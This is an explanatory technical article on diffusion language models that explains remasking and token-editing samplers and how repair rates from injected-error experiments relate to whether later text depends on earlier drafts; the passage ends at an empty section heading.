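# What repair rates show about whether diffusion language models depend on their earlier drafts

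## How diffusion language models revise drafts and what a repair rate counts

A diffusion language model writes a passage by working on all of its positions together, over a series of steps. It starts from a canvas, a fixed-length stretch of blank or random positions, and fills and revises it until it holds finished text. Most language models are instead autoregressive, meaning they add tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time from left to right and don't change them afterward. Each step of a diffusion model leaves a readable draft, and any token in that draft is a draft token, whether or not it remains in the finished text.

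Those drafts interest people who want to know how a model arrived at its output. With autoregressive models, researchers read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, to look for mistakes and misbehaviour. A diffusion model's drafts look like a similar record. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked Google DeepMind's text diffusion model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before its reasoning. At step 4 the top prediction for the answer was 9. Over the next three steps the reasoning further down the canvas took shape, and the answer became 8 (which is right if 400 itself is excluded). This looks like a wrong guess that the later reasoning corrected. In another case, they describe a draft digit as causally necessary for the numbers that follow it, although a different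 token takes its place in the finished text.

Interpretations like these hold only if later steps used the draft tokens. A token can stay in a draft for many steps without affecting anything else. One way to test whether it matters is to insert a wrong token into the draft and see what the model does with it. The usual summary of such a test is the repair rate, the share of inserted errors that are corrected by the end. How to interpret that rate depends on how tokens enter a draft and what can remove them.

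### Filling the canvas

The most common design is masked diffusion. The canvas starts as a row of mask tokens, which are placeholders for text not yet written. At each pass, the model reads the prompt and the whole canvas and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position. A separate rule, the sampler, picks some of the masked positions and writes tokens into them. In the common version that Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026) describe in *ReMaRL*, the sampler fills a set number of positions per pass, choosing those where the proposed token has the highest probability. A position that holds a token is visible, meaning the model reads it at the next pass as context for the positions still masked.

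In this example with made-up probabilities, a model receives a prompt for a sentence about a market stall and fills a canvas of five positions, with one token per word. On the first pass, it gives "bread" a probability of 0.8 at the fourth position and "daily" 0.7 at the fifth, and no token exceeds 0.5 at any other position. The sampler reveals those two words, so on the second pass the model reads three masks followed by "bread daily". The sentence could open with "They sell" or "She sells", so the model gives "They" and "She" 0.5 each at the first position, and "sell" and "sells" 0.5 each at the second. If the sampler reveals both positions in this pass and draws each token independently, the two words disagree in number half the time. If it draws "She" and "sell", and the third pass adds "fresh", the canvas reads "She sell fresh bread daily".

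The clashing pair comes from *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, where Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use it to show how filling positions in parallel produces errors. A left-to-right model would already have had "She" in its context when it chose the verb.

By the third pass, there is enough context to choose the second word with confidence. If the second position were masked again, the model would read "She", a gap, and "fresh bread daily", and might give "sells" a probability of 0.97. The decoding algorithm determines whether that position is masked again. In *TIPS*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model, which supplies the token to place, from the decoding algorithm, which selects the positions that will be visible next. The same model can therefore produce different text under different samplers, even with the same number of passes.

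### Three ways to treat a visible token

The standard samplers for masked diffusion never change a visible token. At each step, their update rule copies the visible tokens and either fills each masked position or leaves it masked. "Sell" therefore stays to the end, even if the model would now predict a different token there. Wang and colleagues call this the "failure to remask" property.

The term "remasking" does not always mean revising visible tokens. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter masked model that many later experiments build on, and calls one of its sampling rules "low-confidence remasking". This rule only chooses which predictions to reveal. At each pass, the algorithm makes a provisional prediction at every masked position and then hides the least confident of these predictions again. Tokens that were already visible get the maximum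 confidence of 1, so they stay. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) likewise describes this sampler as remasking a fraction of the newly predicted tokens. When a description of an experiment mentions "remasking", readers should therefore check which tokens the rule can hide. From here on, remasking always means returning a visible token to the mask state so that the model predicts the position again.

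Wang and colleagues built ReMDM, a sampler that lets a diffusion language model revise tokens it has already filled in. At each step, ReMDM masks each visible token again with probability σ. A later pass then fills the reopened position using the context available at that point. When σ is zero, ReMDM is identical to the standard sampler. It doesn't require retraining the model, and Wang and colleagues ran their text experiments on models from earlier work that had been trained without it.

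Even when σ is only 0.05 per step, a token has a 64% chance of reopening at least once in twenty steps (1 − 0.95²⁰). However, the schedule limits σ because it sets how much of the canvas must be visible after each step. If a step is meant to raise the visible share from α to α′, σ cannot exceed (1 − α′)/α. This limit is 0.9 for a step from 50% to 55% visible, about 0.056 for a step from 90% to 95%, and zero for the last step. An error that an experimenter inserts late in the run is therefore unlikely to be reopened under the ordinary schedule. One variant of ReMDM holds the visible share constant for a stretch of steps so that tokens can still be reopened and corrected.

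*Path Planning for Masked Diffusion Model Sampling* (Peng et al., 2025) introduced P2, a sampler that fixes the number of visible positions instead of a remasking probability. As Shibaev and colleagues describe it, P2 scores every position on the canvas at each pass and leaves only the top k visible, where k grows steadily. On a canvas of 256 positions with 32 passes, k is 8 after the first pass, 16 after the second, and so on up to 256. A masked position in the top k receives the model's proposed token. A visible token in the top k stays unchanged, and one outside it is masked again, though its position can return to the top k on a later pass.

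A reopened position may get the same token back. Zhang and colleagues trained a small controller, TIPS, to decide which positions of a LLaDA canvas to show and which to hide. Of the hidden tokens they tracked, between 91.5% and 98.2% came back unchanged, depending on the version of TIPS and the number of passes.

Remasking also lets a masked model revise tokens that it was not trained to edit directly. LLaDA's training objective scores predictions only at masked positions. As Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, a network trained this way does not learn to modify a token that is already there. Once the token is masked, the network can predict it as it did in training. Models that overwrite visible tokens directly need some other training.

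One of them is LLaDA2.1, which Bie, Cao and colleagues (*LLaDA2.1*, 2026) trained both to fill masks and to recover the original text from random wrong tokens. Its update rule has two thresholds. The model fills a masked position with its top candidate if that candidate's probability is above the first threshold. It replaces an existing token if the top candidate is a different token with a probability above the second threshold. Everything else stays the same. In the bread sentence, "sells" at 0.97 would overwrite "sell" in a single pass, without "sell" being masked first.

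The second threshold can leave an obvious error in place. In *Targeted Remasking*, Yao (2026) gave the smaller LLaDA2.1 model the sentence "He felt very purple." The model assigned "purple" a probability of about 0.00002, but it spread the probability across alternatives such as "sad" (0.12), "happy" (0.11) and "excited" (0.05). None reached the threshold of 0.5, so "purple" stayed. Given the same probabilities, a sampler that hides any token with a very low probability would have reopened the position.

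SCDD, from Wang, Wang and colleagues' *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026), replaces tokens without any such threshold. It is trained on text in which some tokens are masked and others are random. When it generates, it draws a new token at each visible position, after multiplying the model's probability for each candidate by a factor that strongly favours the current token. Most tokens therefore stay the same at each step, but one that the model rates as very improbable can be replaced immediately. In the paper's example, the text at step 127 of 128 still contains "The Lions haveulhu a report", which becomes "The Lions have received a report" at step 128. Other models, including DiffusionGemma, don't use masks and start from random tokens. Schiff and colleagues train a masked model on its own mistaken outputs, then alternate between filling masks and rewriting visible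 tokens.

### The repair rate as a fraction

An injected error is a wrong token that an experimenter puts in place of a draft token. The repair rate is the fraction of injected errors that are right again at a stated stopping point. The denominator includes errors that the sampler never reopened.

Zhang and colleagues report all the counts behind their repair rate. They had the version of TIPS that writes its text in two blocks answer 1,819 mathematics problems, and kept the 1,095 responses that an automatic checker accepted. For each of these, they rebuilt the partly finished canvas as it stood three quarters of the way through the first block, replaced eight visible tokens with random ones, and let generation run to the end. This gave 8,760 injected errors. They scored repairs in the strictest way, requiring the original token to be back in its original position at the end. This happened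 in 5,830 cases, a rate of 66.6%. Another seven tokens came back at some point but were gone again by the end, so they do not count. The rate also excludes the problems that the model originally got wrong.

Rates measured at different stopping points are different quantities, even when their names are similar. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) reports a "fix rate" after a single pass of the model. Plain LLaDA fixed 13.1% of the random tokens when they filled 10% of the positions, and 1.1% when they filled half. This rate measures what the model would write if every position were open to change, and the training gap described above is a likely reason it is so low.

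Under LLaDA's standard sampler, the repair rate on the same strict scoring would be zero, because an injected error is a visible token and that sampler never changes visible tokens. When TIPS chose which positions to show and the LLaDA weights were frozen, Zhang and colleagues found rates between 42.5% and 76.5%. The two experiments used different texts and different numbers of errors, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, the rate on LLaDA models ranges from zero to about three quarters, so it cannot depend on the model alone.

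The fraction also leaves out clean tokens that the model changes. In the *DSL-LLaDA* test with 10% random tokens, LLaDA left 90.9% of the clean tokens unchanged. In a text of 100 tokens, it would fix about one error and alter about eight clean tokens. The adapted model that the paper proposes kept more than 98% of clean tokens at every level of corruption. The repair rate should be read alongside the share of clean tokens kept, because a model that rewrote everything at random would also repair an occasional error.

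### Intervention, clean control and dependence

Putting an error into a draft is an intervention, meaning that the experimenter changes one thing and holds everything else fixed. Observing drafts cannot replace this, because if the answer changes from 9 to 8 just as the reasoning fills in, the reasoning may have changed the answer, or both may have followed from the prompt and other parts of the canvas. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies the same idea to models that write an intermediate text, such as a checklist, before they make a decision. The experimenter edits the checklist, leaves the original input alone, and checks whether the decision changes to match. If it does not, the model may have been working from the input all along, even if the checklist seemed to explain the decision. In a diffusion model, the experimenter edits the draft instead, by stopping the run at some step, overwriting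 a token, and letting the run continue.

The experimenter then needs to compare the result with a clean control, which is a second run from the same intermediate state without the error. This control is needed even when the experimenter already has the finished text from the original run, as Zhang and colleagues' results show. All 1,095 of their reference answers were correct. When they continued from the rebuilt states with no error injected, 1,076 answers were correct, perhaps because TIPS makes its show-or-hide decisions partly at random. With eight errors injected, 1,001 were correct. Measured against the original answers, the errors seem to have removed 94 correct answers, but the net loss measured against the clean control is 75.

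Such a comparison can establish dependence. A later outcome depends on a draft token if a different token would have changed that outcome. The outcome has to be named, because the same token can affect one outcome and not another. In the stall example, when "She" is visible and the verb is still a mask, changing "She" to "They" will very likely make the verb come out as "sell" instead of "sells", so the verb depends on that draft token. The word "daily" at the end probably does not.

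The repair rate counts only whether the right token returns at the position the experimenter edited. Dependence usually concerns something else, such as the verb, a later line of reasoning or the final answer, so the two need not rise and fall together. With one injected error per problem, the version of TIPS that works on the whole canvas at once repaired 42.5% of the errors and ended with 8 fewer correct answers than its clean control, out of 1,047. The two-block version, with the error in its first block, repaired 76.5% and ended with 35 fewer, out of 1,095. The two versions had different numbers of passes left after the error and started from different sets of answers, and each result comes from a single training run, so the comparison is weak evidence about which design is better. But it does show that a high repair rate does not mean the errors had no effect on the answer.

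## Why one repair rate fits several causal histories

An error can harm predictions at other positions before the model repairs it, because the wrong token stays on the canvas for at least one pass and the model uses it to predict those positions. The repair rate records only which token ends up at the edited position, so runs with very different effects elsewhere can produce the same rate.

Some made-up runs on an arithmetic problem show how one repair rate can fit several causal histories. Suppose an experimenter asks a model how much money a shop takes in if it has 16 lamps, breaks 3, gives away 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. Every number and sign is one token. At some step the draft reads "16 - 3 - 4 = 9, and 9 x 2 = 18". The experimenter changes the first 9 to an 8 and lets the run continue.

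### Where the effect of a draft token can go

The 8 can affect which token is at its own position later. Under LLaDA's standard sampler, the 8 stays there. A sampler that can revise tokens may also keep it, simply because the model reads the 8 when predicting that position. *Learning from Context* (2026) tested for this effect in diffusion models that work on noisy versions of tokens. The experiment put a wrong token into one of 128 positions, let all the positions evolve for another 128 calls, and checked which token the edited position ended with. A model that predicts each position from the others alone recovered the original token more often than models that also read the position's own input, which tended to keep the wrong token when the edit came late.

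The 8 can also affect other positions, because the model uses it as context when predicting them. Yao measured how strong such an effect can be, using the smaller LLaDA2.1 model and the sentence "I went to France and visited the ... Tower", with a mask before "Tower". The model gave "Eiffel" a probability of 0.97. When Yao masked "France" as well, "Eiffel" still got 0.82. With "Japan" in place of "France", the model gave "Tokyo" 0.91. With "banana", the probability of "Eiffel" fell to 0.33, but no single wrong answer dominated.

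The 8 can affect the final answer through either route. If the model writes 16 as the product, it will probably also give 16 dollars as the answer. Later text can also affect earlier text. Once the rest of the line reads "8 x 2 = 16", the model has that text as context for the first position and is more likely to put an 8 there.

In a causal graph of this process, one arrow runs from the 8 to later tokens at its own position and another to later tokens elsewhere. Arrows also run in both directions between those two groups, since each is context for the other at the next pass, and from both groups to the final answer. The repair rate measures only the token at the edited position when the run ends. *Learning from Context* also reports only this measurement. It is enough to answer the paper's question of whether a model relies on a position's own input, but it would not show whether the other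 127 positions used the wrong token.

### Runs that end with the 9 restored

In the simplest case, changing the 9 to an 8 doesn't affect the rest of the line. Suppose the model computed "9 x 2 = 18" from the prompt before it wrote the first 9. After the edit, it reads "16 - 3 - 4 =" and gives the 8 a low probability. The sampler masks the 8, and the next pass puts the 9 back.

Diffusion models sometimes write the answer first. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) found that, in runs that ended with the correct answer, answer tokens changed far less often than reasoning tokens and tended to settle earlier. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that a model can make its final answer permanent while the reasoning that precedes it in the text is still unresolved. A wrong number that enters the reasoning after that point cannot affect the answer.

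Now suppose the second half of the line is still masked when the experimenter makes the edit. On the next pass, the model uses the 8 and writes "8 x 2 = 16". A few passes later, the sampler reopens the first position and the model restores the 9. The multiplication no longer fits, so the sampler reopens it too, and the model writes "9 x 2 = 18". The experimenter counts one repaired error, and the finished text is the same as it would have been without the 8, even though the 8 caused the draft to contain 16 instead of 18 for several steps.

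An error could affect other tokens even if the model repairs it immediately. In a test of SCDD, Wang and colleagues replaced between 5 and 50 tokens in ordinary text and ran a single pass. The model changed nearly every wrong token and restored between 64.4% and 69.4% of them exactly. But the same pass also computes predictions for all the other positions from text that still contains the errors. With five errors per text, the restoration rate was highest, yet the perplexity (roughly, how improbable a separate language model finds the text) rose from 22.0 to 23.8. The pass probably made some of the other tokens worse, although the result does not show whether the errors were the reason.

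The same ambiguity arises with autoregressive models. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a correct chain of thought and had the model continue from there. The model sometimes reached the right answer by ignoring the altered step and sometimes by correcting it. Jia and Mu used a second language model to sort 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error. It classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of them as having ignored the altered step, depending on how its instructions were worded. Two human annotators were far more consistent, giving the same label to 97.4% of a sample of 500, so a careful reader can usually make the distinction. But the annotators could read the whole continuation, including any remark such as "wait, the problem says 3". A diffusion model that corrects the 8 and then the 16 leaves no trace of either in its finished text.

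The mix of ignored and propagated errors also varies with the task. When Jia and Mu changed numbers or operations in the reasoning for grade-school word problems, the error propagated to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations. In harder multistep arithmetic, changed numbers propagated to a wrong answer in 64.5%. If diffusion models vary as much, an experimenter who learns why errors are usually repaired on one benchmark cannot assume the same explanation holds on another.

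The model can also restore the 9 because the 9 influenced other text before the edit. Suppose the model wrote the first 9, read it, and only then wrote "9 x 2 = 18". When the experimenter changes the first 9 to an 8, the rest of the line still implies a 9, and the model restores it. A high repair rate can therefore occur because later text depended on the original token, so it doesn't show that the token was unimportant.

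At the moment of the edit, this canvas is identical to the one on which the model worked out the product first. If the sampler carries only the canvas from one step to the next, both runs will continue in the same way, and no measurement made after the edit can distinguish them. A product that was on the canvas before the 9 cannot have depended on it, but one that appeared afterward may still have come from the prompt. To find out whether the product depended on the 9, the experimenter has to intervene before the model writes the product.

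### Runs that end with the 8 still in place

The natural explanation for an unrepaired error is that the later text relies on it. For example, the second half of the line is still masked when the edit is made, the model then writes "8 x 2 = 16", and the run ends with 16 dollars as the answer. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) calls a similar failure "error locking", in which a sampler freezes a wrong token early and treats it as reliable context in later passes.

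A frozen token may also have no effect on the rest of the text. If the model works out the product from the prompt, and the sampler never reopens the first position, the finished text reads "16 - 3 - 4 = 8, and 9 x 2 = 18". The final answer is right, and the 8 remains only because the sampler kept it fixed. The experimenter could check for this by masking the position by hand and seeing what the model predicts there.

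Samplers that can reopen tokens miss errors too, partly because the model's confidence doesn't reliably show where the errors are. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) put wrong tokens into computer programs and checked whether the position with the lowest confidence was one of them. For Dream, a masked model with seven billion parameters, this was true only 9.4% of the time, even though its average confidence was much lower on wrong tokens than on clean ones. A sampler that reopened the least confident position would usually have picked a clean token. LLaDA2.1's editing rule can miss errors for a different reason. It changes a token only when another ranks first, so a doubtful token stays if it is still the model's top prediction. Yao (2026) illustrates this with a made-up sentence in *Remask, Don't Replace*.

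The 8 can also survive after the sampler has reopened its position. Suppose the model has written "8 x 2 = 16" and then added "The shop sold 8 lamps for 16 dollars". When the sampler masks the first 8, everything to its right is now consistent with an 8, so the model writes it again. If the sampler had reopened the position one pass after the edit, the model would have restored the 9. Yao describes this as a loop in which two errors reinforce each other until the text settles into a stable but wrong state. In this case the low repair rate does reflect dependence on the earlier draft and should not be attributed to the sampler.

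In both this loop and the case of the 9 that returns because of the text around it, a token shapes the nearby text, which then leads the model to produce the same token again. Frković, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether this mechanism explains why reopened tokens so often return unchanged. They used WINO, a sampler that masks a visible token again if the model would give it too low a probability from the surrounding text. On LLaDA, roughly 75% to 90% of the remasked tokens came back the same. On the grade-school problems, the average share that returned unchanged was 74.6% when the answer was right and 77.9% when it was wrong, so a token's return is weak evidence of whether the text is correct.

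To test whether the surrounding text made reopened tokens return, Frković and colleagues also masked each token's neighbours. In one version these were the tokens one or two places to either side, and in another they were the tokens the sampler had revealed in the same step or the next one. The share of tokens that returned did not fall, and often rose. The researchers conclude that the model's own prediction at the position favours the old token.

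This is evidence against the mechanism as the usual explanation on LLaDA, but it doesn't rule out the mechanism in a case like the lamp problem. Masking two places on either side of the first number there would hide "4 =" and ", and" but leave the second 9 and the 18 visible. The test also used tokens that the model had chosen itself and might well choose again, whereas an injected error is usually a token it would not have chosen.

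### Counting pairs of runs

A paired continuation compares the run with the 8 to its clean control at every step after the edit, which shows some of what the repair rate misses. If the sampler is deterministic, any difference between the two drafts comes from the edit. A pair shows spillover if the drafts differ at any position other than the edited one at any of these steps. The following counts are illustrative, with 100 pairs for each result.

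| Original token restored | Spillover | Runs that could produce this result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | The model usually corrects the 8, and the other numbers never change |
| 80 | 30 | The model corrects the 8 just as often, but in some runs it writes 16 first |
| 0 | 0 | The sampler never reopens the position, and the model takes the product from the prompt |
| 0 | 60 | The sampler never reopens the position, and the product often becomes 16 |

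The first two results both have a repair rate of 80%, but other text depended on the edited token in none of the pairs in one result and in 30 pairs in the other. The two results with a repair rate of zero differ more, since one has spillover in no pairs and the other in 60. The repair rate also does not rank the results by dependence, because the result with an 80% repair rate and spillover in 30 pairs shows more dependence than one of the results with no repairs and less than the other.

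Reporting both totals is better, but it doesn't show how many of the repaired errors had also changed something else. If 100 pairs include 80 restored tokens and 30 cases of spillover, that number could be anywhere from 10 (80 + 30 − 100) to 30. To find the exact number, the experimenter has to record both outcomes for each pair.

A count of zero spillover covers only what happened after the edit, so it would leave out a product that the model had written earlier because of the original 9. An unchanged product also does not prove that the model ignored the edited position, because the model could have gotten the same number from "16 - 3 - 4".

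### Dependence during the run and in the finished text

The count of 30 pairs with spillover depends on comparing the drafts at every step. Suppose that in 25 of those pairs, the product became 16 and later returned to 18, with everything else the same at the end. Comparing only the finished texts would then give a count of 5. Both counts would be correct, because in those 25 pairs the edited token changed the product at an intermediate step but not in the finished text.

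If two finished texts differ, their drafts must have differed by the last step, so dependence in the finished text implies dependence during the run. But dependence during the run can disappear before the end, as when the model corrects both the 8 and the 16.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, makes a similar distinction for attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. When a diffusion model completes "The capital of France is", a researcher can ask what explains its prediction at an intermediate state, or which stage of the process was most responsible for the final "Paris". Nguyen argues that these questions need different tests, and that a score means little until the researcher states which question it answers.

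The step at which an experimenter measures the answer can matter a great deal. In an example from *Time Is a Feature* (2025), a model had the correct answer to a mathematics problem, 25, at step 55, but had replaced it with 2 by step 64, the last one. Editing a token at step 50 could have affected the answer at step 55 quite differently from the answer at step 64. The timing of the intervention matters too. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) re-masked tokens partway through generation and found that one stretch of steps, not the earliest, had a disproportionate effect on the final outcome, though this finding comes from only three runs.

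The model can also reason its way to the right answer and then state a wrong one. Yao examined 194 wrong answers that LLaDA2.1 gave to Chinese elementary mathematics problems. In 155 of them, the reasoning had reached the right answer, but the model then garbled it, for instance by turning 18 into 188. This share probably depends heavily on the set-up, because the same model scored 82.3% on this benchmark in Yao's test and 92.3% in *Remask, Don't Replace*. Still, restoring the 9, and even the 18 after it, does not guarantee that the model will answer 18.

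The kind of dependence that matters varies with the claim. Engels and colleagues call a DiffusionGemma draft digit causally necessary for later numbers. This is at least a claim about dependence during the run, so the digit's replacement does not count against it. A paired run would count against it if the experimenter changed the digit and the later numbers came out the same, provided that the model had no other way to arrive at them.

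## Choosing the injected error and scoring its repair

The repair rate depends partly on which error the experimenter injects. Changing the 9 in the lamp problem to "banana" would probably give a higher rate than changing it to an 8, because "banana" fits nothing else on the canvas, whereas 8 is a possible result of a subtraction. The rate also depends on how many errors the experimenter injects, when and into which responses, and what counts as a repair.

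### Random, plausible and model-made errors

The experiments on TIPS, SCDD and LLaDA described above drew their wrong tokens at random from the vocabulary. This is convenient because a random token is almost always wrong, so nobody has to check it. But it is also almost always out of place, since only a few of the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary fit any given gap. A model can therefore often spot the error from grammar alone, without checking any arithmetic.

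A plausible alternative replaces the original token with another of the same kind, such as another digit or another country. It is harder to spot, and it can lead the model to make the rest of the text match it. In Yao's Eiffel Tower example, "banana" mostly made the model less certain, while "Japan" led it to "Tokyo". Once "Tokyo" is in the text, "Japan" no longer looks wrong. But a plausible alternative may not be an error. If the experimenter changes "fresh" to "warm" in "They sell fresh bread daily", a model that keeps "warm" has not failed. An automatic check works for calculations, but someone has to judge each replacement in ordinary prose.

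The experimenter can also study the model's own mistakes instead of injecting errors. The model gave these tokens a high probability when it wrote them, and the text that made them likely is often still there. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines such mistakes in 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, where each cell has exactly one correct digit. The researchers trained LLaDA on worked puzzles, masked one wrong digit at a time, and had the model predict it again with the rest of the canvas unchanged. On average, the model gave the same wrong digit a probability of 0.869. When they masked the digit sixteen steps after the model had written it, the probability was 0.962.

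The model's confidence is also a poor guide to which of its digits are wrong. Given a random wrong digit and a random correct one, the model was less confident in the wrong one only 68.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activations ranked such pairs correctly 83.8% of the time. The activations therefore contain information about the model's errors that a sampler based on confidence would miss.

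### Evidence from training error correctors

Several groups have compared random and model-made errors as training data. Their results are indirect evidence about repair rates, but they suggest that random errors are easier to repair than model-made ones.

In *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion*, Meshchaninov, Shibaev and colleagues (2026) trained an error detector on drafts from a frozen diffusion model. They counted every token that differed from a reference text as an error. They report that training on random substitutions was less effective, but give no figures for this. They argue that random substitutions are much easier to detect than the plausible mistakes a diffusion model makes. Their labels are imperfect, since a token can differ from the reference and still be correct.

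*RIV* (Li, Qiao and Ma, 2025) does give scores for detectors trained on different kinds of error, using a diffusion model that answers questions about images. On a test of visual mathematics problems, the model scored 56.3 without a detector, 56.2 with one trained on random replacements, 56.4 with one trained on replacements concentrated on important words, and 57.2 with one trained on the model's own errors. These differences are small, but the researchers also read the outputs and found that the detector trained on random replacements caught grammar and spelling mistakes while missing errors of logic. They argue that with hand-made perturbations, many easy errors drown out the few that resemble faulty reasoning.

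ProSeCo, Schiff and colleagues' method, trains LLaDA to recover the correct text from its own top predictions. They compared it with the same model fine-tuned on a mixture of masks and random tokens. Even without extra correction steps during generation, ProSeCo scored higher on all four benchmarks. It scored 69.5% against 64.0% on one coding test, but only 57.4% against 56.9% on the other. ProSeCo runs the model twice per training step, so some of the gain could come from extra computation. But doubling the training of a version that used only masks did not close its gap with ProSeCo.

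LLaDA2.1 learned to edit by correcting random substitutions. In *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, Yao (2026) trained the smaller version of the model a little further, mostly on errors it had made itself. Accuracy on CMATH, a set of Chinese elementary mathematics problems, rose from 82.3% to 87.8%, while the average number of edits per problem fell from 11.9 to 7.5. Yao did not do a matching run with random errors, leaving that for future work, so the further training itself may explain part of the gain.

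LLaDA2.1 and SCDD learned to undo random token errors, so their repair rates on injected random tokens probably overstate how well they fix their own mistakes. It is unclear by how much, because none of these studies measured repair rates for different kinds of error on the same drafts. An experimenter could do so by copying a draft and putting a random token in one copy and a plausible token at the same position in another.

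### A 59.4% repair figure without injected errors

*Targeted Remasking* reports that a new sampling rule "repairs" 59.4% of corrupted final answers on CMATH. Yao got this figure by comparing two complete runs on each of 1,098 problems, so it does not measure how often the model repaired its own errors within a run. The first run used LLaDA2.1's ordinary editing rule and produced the 155 garbled answers mentioned earlier. The second run masked tokens when their probability fell below 0.3, at most once per position, and ended with the right answer on 92 of those 155 problems (59.4%).

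The second run did not start from the garbled answer and may never have produced it. The figure therefore measures how often the new rule avoided a failure, which could include cases with no error to repair.

The denominator also leaves out every problem on which the new rule could have done harm. Masking garbled 30 answers that the ordinary rule had gotten right. The total number of garbled answers fell from 155 to 91, a 41% reduction, after a net two of the remaining failures turned into reasoning errors. That reduction is a better estimate of what someone would gain by switching rules.

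### How many errors, and when they enter

When a text contains more errors, the model has less reliable context for repairing each one, but the repair rate may fall only slightly. In Wang and colleagues' one-pass test of SCDD, the share of errors restored was only five percentage points lower with fifty errors in a text than with five. SCDD works on texts of 512 tokens, so fifty errors affect just under 10% of the positions. LLaDA's one-pass rate fell almost to zero when half the tokens were wrong.

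Putting several errors in one response also makes the sample look larger than it is, because repairs in the same response tend to succeed or fail together. Zhang and colleagues put eight errors in each response, for a total of 8,760. If the correlation between repairs in the same response were 0.2 (a made-up value), the variance of the repair rate would grow by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4, and the 8,760 errors would give only as much precision as about 3,650 independent ones. Using one error per response avoids this problem and makes it clear which error caused any change elsewhere.

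The same replacement can be easy to repair at one step and nearly impossible at another. In one of Yao's examples, the right answer was 857. When the 8 was in place but the 5 and 7 were still masked, the model gave 8 a probability of 0.11 and 6 a probability of 0.64. Once the 5 and 7 were in place, it gave 8 a probability of 0.94. Changing the 8 to a 6 at the earlier step would inject a token to which the model already gave a higher probability than the correct one.

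This suggests injecting errors late, when there is more text to contradict them. Similarly, Meshchaninov and colleagues found that a sampler that reopens tokens at random produced very poor text when used from the start, and worked best when it took over for roughly the last 20% to 40% of generation. But a late error also leaves the sampler fewer passes in which to reopen it, and some models in *Learning from Context* tended to keep late errors. As the Sudoku result shows, a model-made error can also become harder to remove the longer it stays, perhaps because the model fits later text to it. Injecting errors later can therefore raise or lower the repair rate, and an average over injection steps could hide both effects. Experimenters should report the rate for each injection step, along with the number of passes remaining.

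### Which responses are eligible

Experimenters often inject errors only into responses with a correct final answer, as Zhang and colleagues did, because the original token in a wrong response may be wrong too, and putting it back would not be a repair. But the repair rate then covers only problems that the model can already solve. Wrong responses also contain many correct tokens, and the model may be worse at restoring those. If it restored 67% of errors in the 60% of responses with correct answers, and would restore 40% in the rest, the rate across all responses would be about 56%.

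The choice of tokens matters in a similar way. Only visible tokens can receive an error, and many samplers reveal the model's most confident predictions first. The tokens eligible at an early step are therefore likely to be the easiest for the model to predict, and probably also the easiest to restore.

Testing repair only on problems the model has failed makes repair look harder. Oh and colleagues used the answer key to reopen every wrong digit in the model's answers to 77 Sudoku puzzles it had failed. This fixed 6 puzzles. When they also reopened some of the reasoning before the answer, the best single setting fixed 13, and choosing the best setting for each puzzle fixed 15. They conclude that the surrounding text keeps supporting the mistake. That probably explains some of the failures, but 62 puzzles stayed unsolved even with the best setting for each, and the model may be unable to solve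 many of those.

A test that includes both right and wrong responses needs separate results for each. *LOCKR* (2026) points out that overall accuracy after a repair attempt does not distinguish correcting wrong answers from preserving right ones. If 60 of 100 answers are right at first, a method that changes nothing ends with 60 right answers, and so does one that corrects 20 wrong answers and makes 20 right ones wrong.

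Some experiments use outside text instead of the model's own drafts. The SCDD test, for example, used passages from a collection of web text. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) found that a model can be good at recovering corrupted states supplied by the experimenter even when its generation from scratch collapses. A high repair rate on supplied text is therefore weak evidence about what happens to errors in the model's own drafts.

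### What counts as a repair

The following made-up results for 100 injected errors, each in a separate response, show how much the scoring rule can matter.

| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original token restored | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Original token not restored | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The repair rate is 65% if a repair means exact restoration, 85% if it means a right final answer, and 60% if it requires both. These rates all describe the same runs, so comparing two models' repair rates is meaningless unless both are scored by the same rule.

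The 25 responses with a right answer and no restored token are the main source of disagreement. In some, the model may have replaced the error with an equivalent of the original token, such as "nine" for "9". In others, it may have worked out the answer from the prompt and left the error in place. The final-answer rule counts both as repairs, although the model repaired nothing in the second case. In the 5 responses where the model restored the token but gave a wrong answer, the error may have already spread, or the model may have made a mistake in the answer for another reason.

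A third rule counts a response as repaired if the new token means the same as the original. If 10 of the 25 responses contain an equivalent token and no other unrestored response does, the rate becomes 75%. This rule is probably closest to what most people mean by a repair, but someone has to judge equivalence. Jia and Mu had trouble using a language model as a judge, which is a good reason to check a sample of the judgments by hand.

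The SCDD results show why exact restoration can be too strict. About a third of the model's replacements differed from the original tokens. In texts with fifty errors, perplexity still fell from 154.8 to 25.5, which suggests that many of those different tokens fit their surroundings. But a token can fit its surroundings and still change the meaning. If "breaks 3" in the lamp problem became "sells 3", the sentence would read well but the calculation would be wrong. Exact restoration also counts a failure when the model rewrites a phrase and the right word ends up one position to the left.

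Whichever rule they choose, experimenters should record which token ends up in the error's position. *Learning from Context* counts separately how often the final token is the original and how often it is the injected one. In any remaining cases, it is a third token. Exact restoration counts both a wrong replacement and an unchanged error as failures, but only the replacement shows that the position was open to revision.

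### Masking the token instead of replacing it

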